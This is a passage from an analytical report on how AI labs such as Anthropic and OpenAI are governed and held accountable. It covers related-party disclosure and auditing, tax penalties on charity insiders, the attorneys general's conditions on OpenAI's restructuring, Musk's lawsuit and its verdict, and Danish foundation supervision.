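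There are ordinary commercial reasons for this. A supplier that gives Anthropic a discount doesn't want every other customer to ask for it, and Anthropic doesn't want competitors to know what it pays. But a price can be immaterial to investors and still be essential for detecting tunneling. An overcharge of $100 million would be less than a hundredth of a percent of the value of a company worth over $1 trillion, but anyone who could compare the price per pod with what another customer paid would easily notice it.

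Without knowing the revenue targets, outsiders also cannot tell how close Anthropic is to missing one, or how much of Google's money it would risk by delaying a model for safety reasons.

As an alternative to publishing every price, Anthropic's trustees, or a valuer they chose, could read the full contracts and publish an opinion on whether the terms were reasonable. This would protect commercial secrets, but the public would have to trust whoever wrote the opinion.

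The SEC can ask a company to explain or correct its disclosures, but it does not certify that the company's contracts are fair. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries a standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

### What the auditor checks

Auditors can see the contracts without redactions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for auditing listed companies, and its *AS 2410* covers related parties. Under that standard, the auditor's objective is to determine whether the company has properly identified, accounted for and disclosed its relationships and transactions with related parties.

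The auditor begins by asking managers who the company's related parties are, what deals it has made with them, and why it chose them over unrelated businesses. The auditor must then ask similar questions of others likely to know, such as company lawyers and internal auditors, and ask the board's audit committee whether any member has concerns. The auditor must also test whether the company's list of related parties is complete, partly by reading the minutes of board meetings. If something suggests that a related party is missing, the auditor has to look beyond what managers say about it.

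For each significant deal, the auditor reads the contract, compares it with managers' explanation of its purpose, and checks whether the right people approved it. If the other side owes the company money, the auditor considers whether it can pay. Similar checks might have exposed the false valuation claim at Satyam.

*AS 2410* also lists possible signs of a hidden related party, including prices far from the market rate, interest-free loans, and "round-trip" deals, in which each side gives and receives about the same amount. Some of the labs' arrangements with their suppliers slightly resemble round-trip deals, since a supplier can invest money that the lab then spends on the supplier's chips. These relationships are already public, and the resemblance does not make the deals improper, but it gives auditors a good reason to check what each side actually received.

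An auditor generally has to decide whether a price was fair only when a company states in its accounts that it dealt with a related party on "arm's-length" terms, the terms that strangers would have agreed on. The auditor then needs evidence for the statement, even if the company adds "management believes that" to it. If there isn't enough evidence and the company refuses to change its wording, the auditor should issue a qualified or adverse opinion, a warning to investors that something is wrong with the accounts.

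The PCAOB acknowledges that evidence that a deal's terms were fair may not exist. Outside routine deals, managers may be unable to determine what terms unrelated parties would have reached, or whether they would have made the deal at all. A lab buying shares in a fusion start-up would therefore be safest saying nothing about whether the price was fair. In the cooling example, the lab could overpay by $50 million, describe the contract accurately and receive a clean audit opinion.

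The auditor tells the audit committee more, including which significant deals lacked proper approval or seemed to have no business purpose. These warnings could greatly help directors who want to stop a self-serving deal, but the public doesn't see them, and they would achieve little if the directors had already decided to support the insider.

Anthropic changed auditors before its listing. Its exhibits include a letter from the former auditor and consents from two audit firms, according to Rijo. Growing companies often change auditors when they prepare to go public, so the change is not a warning sign by itself. But the current auditor has had less time to learn who Anthropic's insiders are and what else they own.

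### Proposals to loosen the rules

Two SEC proposals from 2026 would reduce what labs have to disclose. The first, from May, would require 60 months of public reporting, up from 12, before a company could count as a "large accelerated filer", the category with the fullest duties (National Law Review). The same proposal includes an exemption from the requirement that an auditor attest to a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and unauthorized deals (Faegre Drinker, 2026). If the SEC adopts the proposal and the exemption covers every company outside the top category, Anthropic could avoid this check until late 2031, despite being one of the most valuable companies in the world.

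The second proposal mainly concerns pay. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) explains that companies would have to give detailed figures only for their chief executive and chief financial officer, instead of for five or more people. A listed OpenAI might then be able to keep Brockman's pay private. Anthropic would find it harder to keep Daniela Amodei's pay private, because the current Item 404 does not exempt the pay of an executive closely related to another. But the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would also amend Item 404, so that requirement could change too.

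Mondaq's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures* reports that SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has also suggested raising the $120,000 threshold. A moderate increase would probably do little harm at an AI lab, where the deals that matter are far larger. Losing the check on internal controls would be worse, since disclosure depends on the company knowing what its insiders own. The existing rules remain in force for now.

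### Insider deals and accounting errors

Kohlbeck and Mayhew (2017), in *Are Related Party Transactions Red Flags?*, tested whether insider deals are a sign of other problems. They collected the deals that companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American stocks, disclosed for 2001, 2004 and 2007. Companies with such deals were more likely to restate their accounts later to correct material errors. The link was concentrated among deals that seemed to reflect the attitude of a company's leaders, such as a loan to a director, rather than a business need, such as a purchase from an affiliated supplier.

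The insider deal did not necessarily cause the accounting error. Leaders who are relaxed about conflicts of interest may also be relaxed about accounting. Jorgensen and Morley suggest a more innocent explanation. Auditors may treat insider deals as a warning, examine those companies more closely and so find more mistakes. They also point out that the disclosure threshold rose from $60,000 to $120,000 in 2006, so the study did not measure quite the same thing in every year.

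Companies with insider deals paid lower audit fees on average, even though their audits should require more work. Their managers may have wanted less scrutiny or simply bargained better. Companies that had the more worrying kind of deal and later restated their accounts paid higher fees, so auditors may have recognized some of the risk in advance. These findings are a reason to look more closely at an AI lab with many personal deals, but not to assume that its accounts are wrong.

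Some evidence suggests that better audits reduce insider deals. *Deficiencies in Auditing Related-Party Transactions* examined 43 cases in which the SEC took action against auditors over such deals. It attributed the failures more to a lack of skepticism and care than to weak standards, and concluded that new standards probably wouldn't have prevented them.

In June 2014, the PCAOB adopted a new standard for auditing insider deals, AS 18, which later became AS 2410. *Economic Consequences of AS 18* (Hope, Lu and Peng, 2025) found that both insider deals and the risk of restatements fell significantly afterward. The reductions were especially large at smaller companies and at companies whose deals mainly benefited a powerful insider, such as the chief executive or board chair. Closer auditing should matter most at these companies, so the pattern supports the idea that the standard helped.

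The evidence is still not conclusive, because the standard took effect across the market and its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed after 2014. The earlier study may also have underestimated rules, since a standard can force an auditor to read the contract even if it cannot make the auditor skeptical.

### Loans to controlling shareholders in China

In *Tunneling through intercorporate loans*, Jiang, Lee and Yue (2010) found that controlling shareholders in China used loans to siphon billions of renminbi from hundreds of listed companies between 1996 and 2006, even though these companies published their accounts. They called this "a particularly brazen form of corporate abuse".

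A loan is a convenient way to tunnel because it doesn't look like a loss at first. If a company lends its owner 1 billion renminbi, it has less cash, but it records the owner's promise to repay as an asset of the same value. Its reported profit need not fall until it admits that the owner may not repay. VoxChina's *Shadow Banking Activities of Non-Financial Firms in China*, citing Jiang and colleagues, notes that these internal loans carried no interest. At a market rate of 6%, the owner would gain 60 million renminbi a year even if they repaid everything, and the full billion if they never did.

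Investors can react to such loans once they know about them. In *Who gains from credit granted between firms?*, He, Lu and Ongena examined 719 announcements of loans between Chinese companies from 2005 to 2012. On average, the lender's share price fell and the borrower's rose, which is consistent with the loan moving value from lender to borrower. But investors may also have taken the loan as a sign that the lender had run out of good projects of its own. The price changes are fairly good evidence of how investors viewed the loans, but they don't show that announcing them prevented any loans.

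Jiang and colleagues report that auditors, institutional investors and regulators all helped limit the abuse. *Corporate governance and tunneling*, another study of Chinese companies, found less of one kind of tunneling at companies with outside directors and clean audit opinions. It found no such benefit from institutional investors, who seemed to choose companies that were already well governed. Clean audit opinions may likewise be a result of less tunneling rather than a cause of it.

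The decade of loans in China suggests that annual accounts are a weak defense when the controlling shareholder doesn't need anyone else's approval. Small shareholders who noticed a loan could sell their shares, but that wouldn't recover the money. Satyam's investors could stop the Maytas deal because the company announced it before paying. An AI lab's yearly list of insider deals will usually be more like the Chinese accounts, because the lab will already have signed most of the contracts listed.

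### What protects charities

Researchers have used the asset-diversion question on Form 990 to study which safeguards are associated with less theft and misuse. One team found 764 reports of diversions at 682 charities from 2008 to 2012. They matched each report with a charity of similar size and type of work that reported no diversion that year, then compared the two groups on eleven governance practices.

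| Practice | Link with fewer diversions when the researchers considered all eleven together |
|---|---|
| Owing money to municipal bondholders | Yes, about 38% less likely |
| Receiving government grants | Yes, about 38% less likely |
| Having an outside audit | Yes, about 35% less likely |
| Managing the charity in-house instead of hiring a management company | Yes, about 35% less likely |
| Board review of Form 990 before filing | Yes |
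| A written conflict-of-interest policy | Yes |
| Receiving donations restricted to a particular use | Yes |
| An audit committee | No clear link |
| A larger share of independent directors | No clear link |
| No family or business ties among leaders | No clear link |
| A whistleblower policy | No clear link |

Independent directors and audit committees may still be useful despite their weak results in the study. Charities with an audit committee usually had an audit too, so the effects of the two were hard to separate. Outside lenders and grant-makers seem to have mattered at least as much as anything the charities did themselves, perhaps because they can demand information and withhold money if they don't like what they learn.

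The researchers emphasized that these are associations. A careful charity may both hire an auditor and lock up its checkbook, in which case the lock could account for some of the benefit attributed to the audit. On the other hand, audits uncover thefts that would otherwise stay hidden, which should make audited charities look worse. The true benefit of an audit could therefore be larger than 35%.

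The bigger difficulty is applying the results to OpenAI. Where charities gave an amount, the average loss was about $1.5 million, and typical cases involved stolen cash, forged checks or false expense claims. Many charities didn't identify who was responsible. An audit that deters a bookkeeper from forging checks may not deter a chief executive from persuading the board to approve an expensive contract.

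Desai and Yetman (2015), in *Constraining Managers without Owners*, studied state laws rather than the practices of individual charities. They counted each state's laws for detecting misconduct at nonprofits, such as reporting requirements, and separately counted its laws for prosecuting it. The 2006 version of their study used 51,917 yearly records from 9,324 public charities and 38,560 from 10,242 foundations, and left out churches, schools and hospitals.

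Desai and Yetman found that charities in states with stronger detection laws spent more of their budgets on charitable work, paid insiders less and were less likely to raise funds inefficiently. Foundations in those states gave away more. The results for prosecution laws were weaker. These laws were associated with lower pay for foundation officers, but that finding depended on how the analysis was set up.

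States with strict laws may differ in other ways, so the researchers also predicted the strictness of each state's laws from its economic characteristics and used those predictions in place of the actual strictness. The results were similar. This is closer to causal evidence than the comparison of individual charities, but it works only if these characteristics affect charities solely through the laws. That is hard to believe, since a rich state might have both stricter laws and more generous donors. A more targeted test found that rules on selling assets seemed to deter self-serving asset sales in particular, which is harder to explain by general differences between states.

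Detection laws also differ from simple publication because they send information to state officials who can investigate and, if necessary, go to court. A foundation's officers have a stronger reason to behave well if they know an official will read their report than if they post a long document nobody opens. OpenAI's required quarterly meetings with the attorneys general's offices may therefore be more useful than another public filing.

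### Auditing a mission

None of these rules requires anyone to check whether a lab is serving its mission. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. By default, the statement does not have to be public or reviewed by an outsider. Nevada is stricter and requires benefit corporations to report every year and assess themselves against a third party's standard. xAI avoided these requirements by giving up its benefit corporation status.

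An auditor could check some of a lab's safety promises if they were specific enough. For example, if a lab promised to devote 10% of its computing power to safety research, an auditor could check the lab's computer records and report that the real figure was 6%. But the lab could reach 10% by relabeling ordinary product testing as safety research, so the auditor would need a definition of safety research written before the lab knew how much computing power it would use for it.

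The auditor could also confirm that a safety committee had met, that it had received a test report before the lab released a model, and that nobody had changed the report afterward. Regular checks like these would make gradual neglect easier to notice. If spending on safety fell from 10% to 8% and then 5%, the lab's trustees or a state official could ask why, even if no single cut was large enough to need their approval.

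A financial auditor can check whether a lab paid $250 million by looking at its bank records, but no record shows how much safety research humanity needs, so an auditor can't verify in the same way that 10% was enough. Two competent reviewers could also examine the same model and disagree about whether the lab should have released it. Their reasons would be worth publishing as expert opinions that others could challenge, but not as a certificate that the lab had kept to its mission.

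## Enforcement by attorneys general, courts and tax authorities

A report that a lab is neglecting its mission achieves little unless someone with legal power acts on it. In the United States, only a few people and offices have that power, and they have more power over OpenAI than over Anthropic because a charity controls OpenAI.

### Who can sue

Stockholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, but only if together they own at least 2% of its shares. At a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At a valuation of $850 billion, 2% of OpenAI is worth $17 billion, so few holders could sue alone. An IPO would lower the threshold to $2 million. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares.

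The threshold applies only to suits about the balance between profit and mission. A stockholder who thinks a director profited from an unfair deal can bring an ordinary suit on the company's behalf with far fewer shares. Suits over the balance are also harder to win, because directors satisfy the law if they were informed and disinterested and made a decision that some sensible person would accept. Members of the public cannot bring either kind of suit as beneficiaries of the mission, even if the mission names them.

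Charities have no stockholders, so state attorneys general represent the people a charity is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Anthropic is not a charity, so these officials have no similar authority over its mission, though they can still enforce other laws against it, such as those on consumer fraud. Otherwise, Anthropic's mission depends on its trustees and on stockholders, most of whom bought their shares to make money.

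### Tax penalties for insider deals

Federal tax law penalizes insiders who take too much from a charity, under one of two sets of rules. Section 4958 of the tax code applies to public charities, which usually get much of their support from the public. It allows deals with insiders but taxes any "excess benefit", the amount by which the insider's gain exceeds what the charity receives in return. Section 4941 applies to private foundations, which typically depend on one family or company. It bans nearly all sales, loans and leases between a foundation and its insiders, even at a fair price, but allows reasonable pay.

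Suppose an organization pays one of its directors $50 million for a building worth $40 million.

| | Public charity (section 4958) | Private foundation (section 4941) |
|---|---|---|
| Would a fair price make the deal legal? | Yes | No |
| First tax on the insider | 25% of the excess, or $2.5 million | 10% of the full price for each year, or $5 million a year |
| Further tax if the insider does not undo the harm | 200% of the excess, or $20 million | 200% of the full price, or $100 million |
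| Tax on a manager who knowingly approved the deal | 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 | 5% of the full price, up to $20,000 |

The insider must also repay the excess $10 million with interest. The penalties on the insider are large enough to matter, but a wealthy director who had approved a deal worth tens of millions would hardly worry about a maximum penalty of $20,000.

A public charity is much less likely to face a penalty if board members with no conflict of interest approve the deal in advance, rely on appropriate data about comparable deals, and promptly record their reasons. The tax authority must then presume that the price was reasonable unless it has enough evidence to rebut the data. This rule sensibly rewards good procedure, and it would have obliged a board like Satyam's to look at the valuation before voting.

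Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so section 4958 covers it. This classification also helps it keep control of OpenAI. A private foundation and its insiders can generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, a limit Congress imposed in 1969. If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, it would face a strict ban on self-dealing, but the stock limit might also force it to give up control of the company it is supposed to oversee.

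It is less clear whether section 4958 covers deals made by the company rather than the foundation. Under federal regulations, a charity can provide an excess benefit indirectly through a company it controls, and controlling a corporation means holding more than half of its stock by votes or by value. The foundation's 26% stake is too small by value, but its power to appoint the board could satisfy the test by votes. Control of a partnership depends instead on shares of profits or capital, so the 2025 conversion to a corporation may have brought more of OpenAI's deals under the rule. Even if the foundation controls the company, the rule applies only when the recipient is an insider or a business in which insiders hold more than 35% of the votes. As on Schedule L, Altman's stake in Helion would not be enough by itself, though the tax authority could argue that he benefited indirectly.

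Tax law may also have given OpenAI a reason to weaken the nonprofit. A charity can lose its tax exemption if it serves private interests too much. In February 2022, Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that included taking formal control away from the nonprofit "to mitigate private benefit risk", according to a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Giving up control of a business that was making investors rich would have made the nonprofit's exemption safer, but it would also have left the business without a charity overseeing it.

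### What California and Delaware required of OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring before they agreed in October 2025 not to oppose it. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the terms in 28 numbered paragraphs, and Delaware published a list of eight commitments that largely match those terms.

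Most of the conditions protect the foundation's control. The foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though neither document describes that power as sole. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all of the board's meetings. Within a year, the foundation also had to have at least one more director with no seat on the company's board. If the foundation still had nine directors, two of them would then sit only on its own board, so removing the whole company board would still require at least three people to vote for their own removal.

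The company must also give the foundation any staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. This gives the foundation a strong formal position, although most of its board members would also be directors of the company.

The table shows which decisions the memorandum covers.

| Decision | Must the foundation approve it in writing? | Must California hear about it first? |
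|---|---|---|
| Changing the company's mission | Yes | Yes, 21 days before |
| Selling the company or its material assets | Yes | Yes, 21 days before, if control changes |
| Materially reducing the rights of the foundation's special stock | Yes | Yes, 21 days before |
| Materially changing the safety committee's authority | The committee belongs to the foundation | Yes, but with no fixed period |
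| Moving either headquarters out of California | Not on the list of required approvals | Yes, 21 days before |
| Buying from, or investing in, a leader's own company | No | No |

None of the conditions specifically covers related-party transactions. The closest is a promise to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and an audit committee made up only of independent directors. California could complain if OpenAI had no such policy, but would find it hard to prove that a weak one was not robust. OpenAI must give three weeks' notice before moving its headquarters to Nevada, but it could make another proposal like the one to invest in Helion without telling either office.

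The headquarters clause shows that California has interests of its own. The memorandum also mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy. An official elected by Californians has good reason to care about them, but they are not the same as the interests of humanity.

### What the attorneys general can still enforce

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. The 21-day notice period does not start until the state has received all the material facts. But the notice does not give the attorney general a veto, so he would probably have to persuade a judge to stop a change, perhaps within three weeks.

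California agreed not to object partly because OpenAI represented that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, so the memorandum is not an official finding that 26% was a fair stake. California's attorney general relied on OpenAI's information and waived none of his rights, so he could reopen the matter if OpenAI turned out to have omitted important facts. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal, which makes it less likely that a simple error in OpenAI's figures went unnoticed.

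Critics of the original plan disagreed about how much the conditions achieved. Weissman, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Both views are reasonable, because the conditions preserved powers that the nonprofit might never use. An attorney general can enforce the foundation's right to remove a director, but would find it much harder to prove that the foundation should have used that right.

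### How Musk got into court

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, arguing that they had accepted the money for an open-source nonprofit and then turned it into a closed, profit-seeking business. He later accused Microsoft of helping them.

OpenAI replied that a donor has no right to enforce a charity's purpose. In California, only the attorney general could do so until 1964, when the state's supreme court extended the right to trustees and others with a "special interest" in the charity. The court reasoned that an attorney general could not police every charity alone. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue over a professorship the donor had endowed at UCLA. The federal judge in Musk's case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, relied on these decisions and on an influential summary of trust law that lists donors among those who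 may sue.

OpenAI also pointed out that much of Musk's money had passed through donor-advised funds, accounts whose donors get an immediate tax deduction but give up ownership of the money. The judge rejected this argument as well, because the funds had followed Musk's advice to give the money to OpenAI. A different ruling would have left many donors unable to enforce the terms of their gifts.

A gift to a charity can create a trust only if it is made for a specific purpose. In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's conversion because it was "a toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. By January 2026 she thought there was enough evidence for a jury to consider the question, but she did not decide that Musk had attached any terms to his gifts.

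The judge had already dismissed the claims made on the nonprofit's behalf, so Musk could sue only over his own gifts. That left nobody in the case to represent the nonprofit as a victim, and it was itself a defendant.

### What the lawsuit revealed

The case uncovered much evidence about how value left the nonprofit. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. In private notes from 2017, Brockman asked "what will take me to $1B?" and wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk. The judge thought other entries could suggest that he intended to deceive Musk, but a jury could have read them as the private worries of someone who was still undecided.

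The January ruling also gives figures for the profit caps. In 2019, investors and employees would have received more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got its share of what remained. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion, $12 billion on the next $2 billion, and $60 billion on the $10 billion it invested in 2023. The $60 billion limit rose by 20% a year from 2025, so it would have reached about $372 billion after ten increases.

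These numbers cast more doubt on the price of the recapitalization. If the claims ahead of the nonprofit had stayed at $250 billion, its old rights would have been worth more than a 26% stake whenever OpenAI was worth more than about $338 billion. OpenAI was worth $500 billion when it converted. But later investments added to those claims, and Microsoft's growing cap could eventually have added hundreds of billions more. The break-even point in 2025 was therefore higher, perhaps much higher.

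### What Musk asked for

Musk first asked for more than $100 billion for himself. OpenAI (2026) told the court that this money would have come from the nonprofit. It quoted Musk's own damages expert, who said that the nonprofit had received "All of it", referring to the gains he had calculated. OpenAI's filing is one side's account, but the quotation is hard to dismiss. The foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the recapitalization, so a complete victory for Musk in a lawsuit about protecting the charity could have taken most of that stake's value.

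Three weeks before the trial, Musk asked instead for the defendants' gains to go to the nonprofit. He also asked the court to reverse the recapitalization, remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, dismiss Altman and Brockman as officers, and supervise OpenAI's future product releases and fundraising. These requests came much closer to remedying harm to the mission. OpenAI objected that Musk had no right to sue on the charity's behalf, and that under California law only a fellow director, a large enough group of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director.

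It also argued that a court could not sensibly supervise every future release. This objection is strong because a judge has no staff to evaluate AI models and might need to settle urgent disputes for decades. Undoing the recapitalization would have taken only one decision, but other investors had bought shares since then. Musk's expert on nonprofits had also testified that he was concerned about earlier restructurings rather than the 2025 one.

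### The verdict and the appeal

By the end of the three-week trial, the jury had two claims against OpenAI to consider, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with the claim against Microsoft. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it.

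The charitable trust claim had a three-year limit, so it was too late if the harm dated from before August 5, 2021. The American Bazaar gives cut-off dates of August 5, 2022 for the second claim and November 14, 2021 for the third. OpenAI said Musk had known enough by 2019, because Altman had sent him the terms of the capped-profit company in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment.

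Musk's argument lost, but it is hard for a donor to sue at the right time when a lab moves away from its mission in small steps over several years. A donor who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, and one who waits until the harm is obvious may miss the deadline. But investors and employees need a deadline, so that they know at some point that a court will not undo what they have built. OpenAI's lawyer accused Musk of holding the claims back to use against a competitor.

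Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the verdict created "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The verdict sets no precedent on that question, because no court decided it. An appeal looks difficult because the judge said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings about what someone knew and when. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably get a new trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI had broken a trust.

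The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. California law generally gives its attorney general ten years to recover charitable property, so a claim over the 2019 transfer could be possible until 2029. The 2025 memorandum covers the recapitalization and reserves the state's rights over other transactions. However, the attorney general may not want to bring such a case after negotiating with OpenAI for more than a year.

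### The inquiries in Washington

The inquiries into Altman's investments began with letters from the Republican-led House Oversight Committee and from a group of Republican state attorneys general, who wrote to the SEC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have authority over the foundation, are both Democrats and were not part of that group.

Musk was one of the largest donors to Republicans in the 2024 election, and the inquiries used information that his lawsuit had made public. This is a reason to be cautious about the letters' conclusions. But much of the underlying information came from financial disclosures and testimony under oath, and facts such as the size of Altman's stake in Helion don't depend on who is investigating.

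Neither inquiry has produced a public finding that Altman did anything wrong, and neither could easily force OpenAI to change a deal. A congressional committee can demand documents and hold hearings, but it cannot fine a company or cancel a contract. It may also lose interest when control of the House changes.

The SEC has more influence while OpenAI is preparing an IPO, since it can delay the offering until OpenAI explains Altman's interests clearly. But it generally cannot stop a poor deal that OpenAI has fully disclosed.

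### Denmark's permanent supervisor

American officials mostly get involved with a charity when it proposes a major change or someone complains. In Denmark, foundations control some of the largest companies, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, and a government agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises these foundations continuously. Foundations need the agency's approval to change their charters, and the agency can remove unfit board members and reduce excessive board pay.

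Foundation-owned companies seem to do well. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and Caspar Rose compared listed Danish companies in 2004 and found that those controlled by foundations performed at least as well financially as the others. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. This is evidence against the idea that a company needs profit-seeking owners to be well run. However, managers may keep their jobs longer because they are good or just because they face less pressure to leave.

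Thomsen and Henry Hansmann studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured the "managerial distance" between each company and its foundation, based partly on how much their leadership overlapped. Companies with more distance performed better financially. Distance did not necessarily cause the better results, because successful companies may find it easier to maintain a separate foundation board. The finding still supports the attorneys general's demand for more foundation directors who do not sit on OpenAI's board.

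None of these studies shows that the Danish supervisor deserves the credit, because it oversees all such foundations and there is no unsupervised Danish group to compare them with. The studies also measured profits and survival, not whether each foundation kept to its purpose. Owning a healthy company may be most of the purpose of a brewery's foundation, but OpenAI could be very profitable for decades and still fail to make AI safe.

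A permanent supervisor would still fill a gap in the American system, because it could ask about insider deals before anyone complained. To supervise an AI lab, it would need staff who understood chip contracts and could tell when a safety team was getting too little computing power. Officials who dealt with one company every week might also become too friendly with it.

### The resources of American regulators

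American charity regulators have few staff. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, a 2016 survey by Cindy Lott and colleagues, counted about 355 full-time positions in state charity offices. If each position cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $71 million a year, less than OpenAI spent on an average day in 2025 (about $93 million, or $34 billion over the year).

The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an attorney general can reassign lawyers to an important case and hire outsiders, as Delaware did. A state also doesn't have to match a company's spending if it can demand the right documents. But two states needed more than a year to review one transaction that OpenAI had announced in advance, and a lab can sign dozens of large contracts in that time.

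Under California's memorandum, the state can hire experts to review any change that requires 21 days' notice, and the foundation must reimburse the reasonable cost. The memorandum does not extend this to ordinary contracts, so the state would have to pay for its own valuation of a deal with a leader's company. Adding large insider deals to the changes that require notice would let the state see the price before OpenAI paid it and hire a valuer at the foundation's expense. Even a $2 million review would cost only 0.4% of a $500 million investment.
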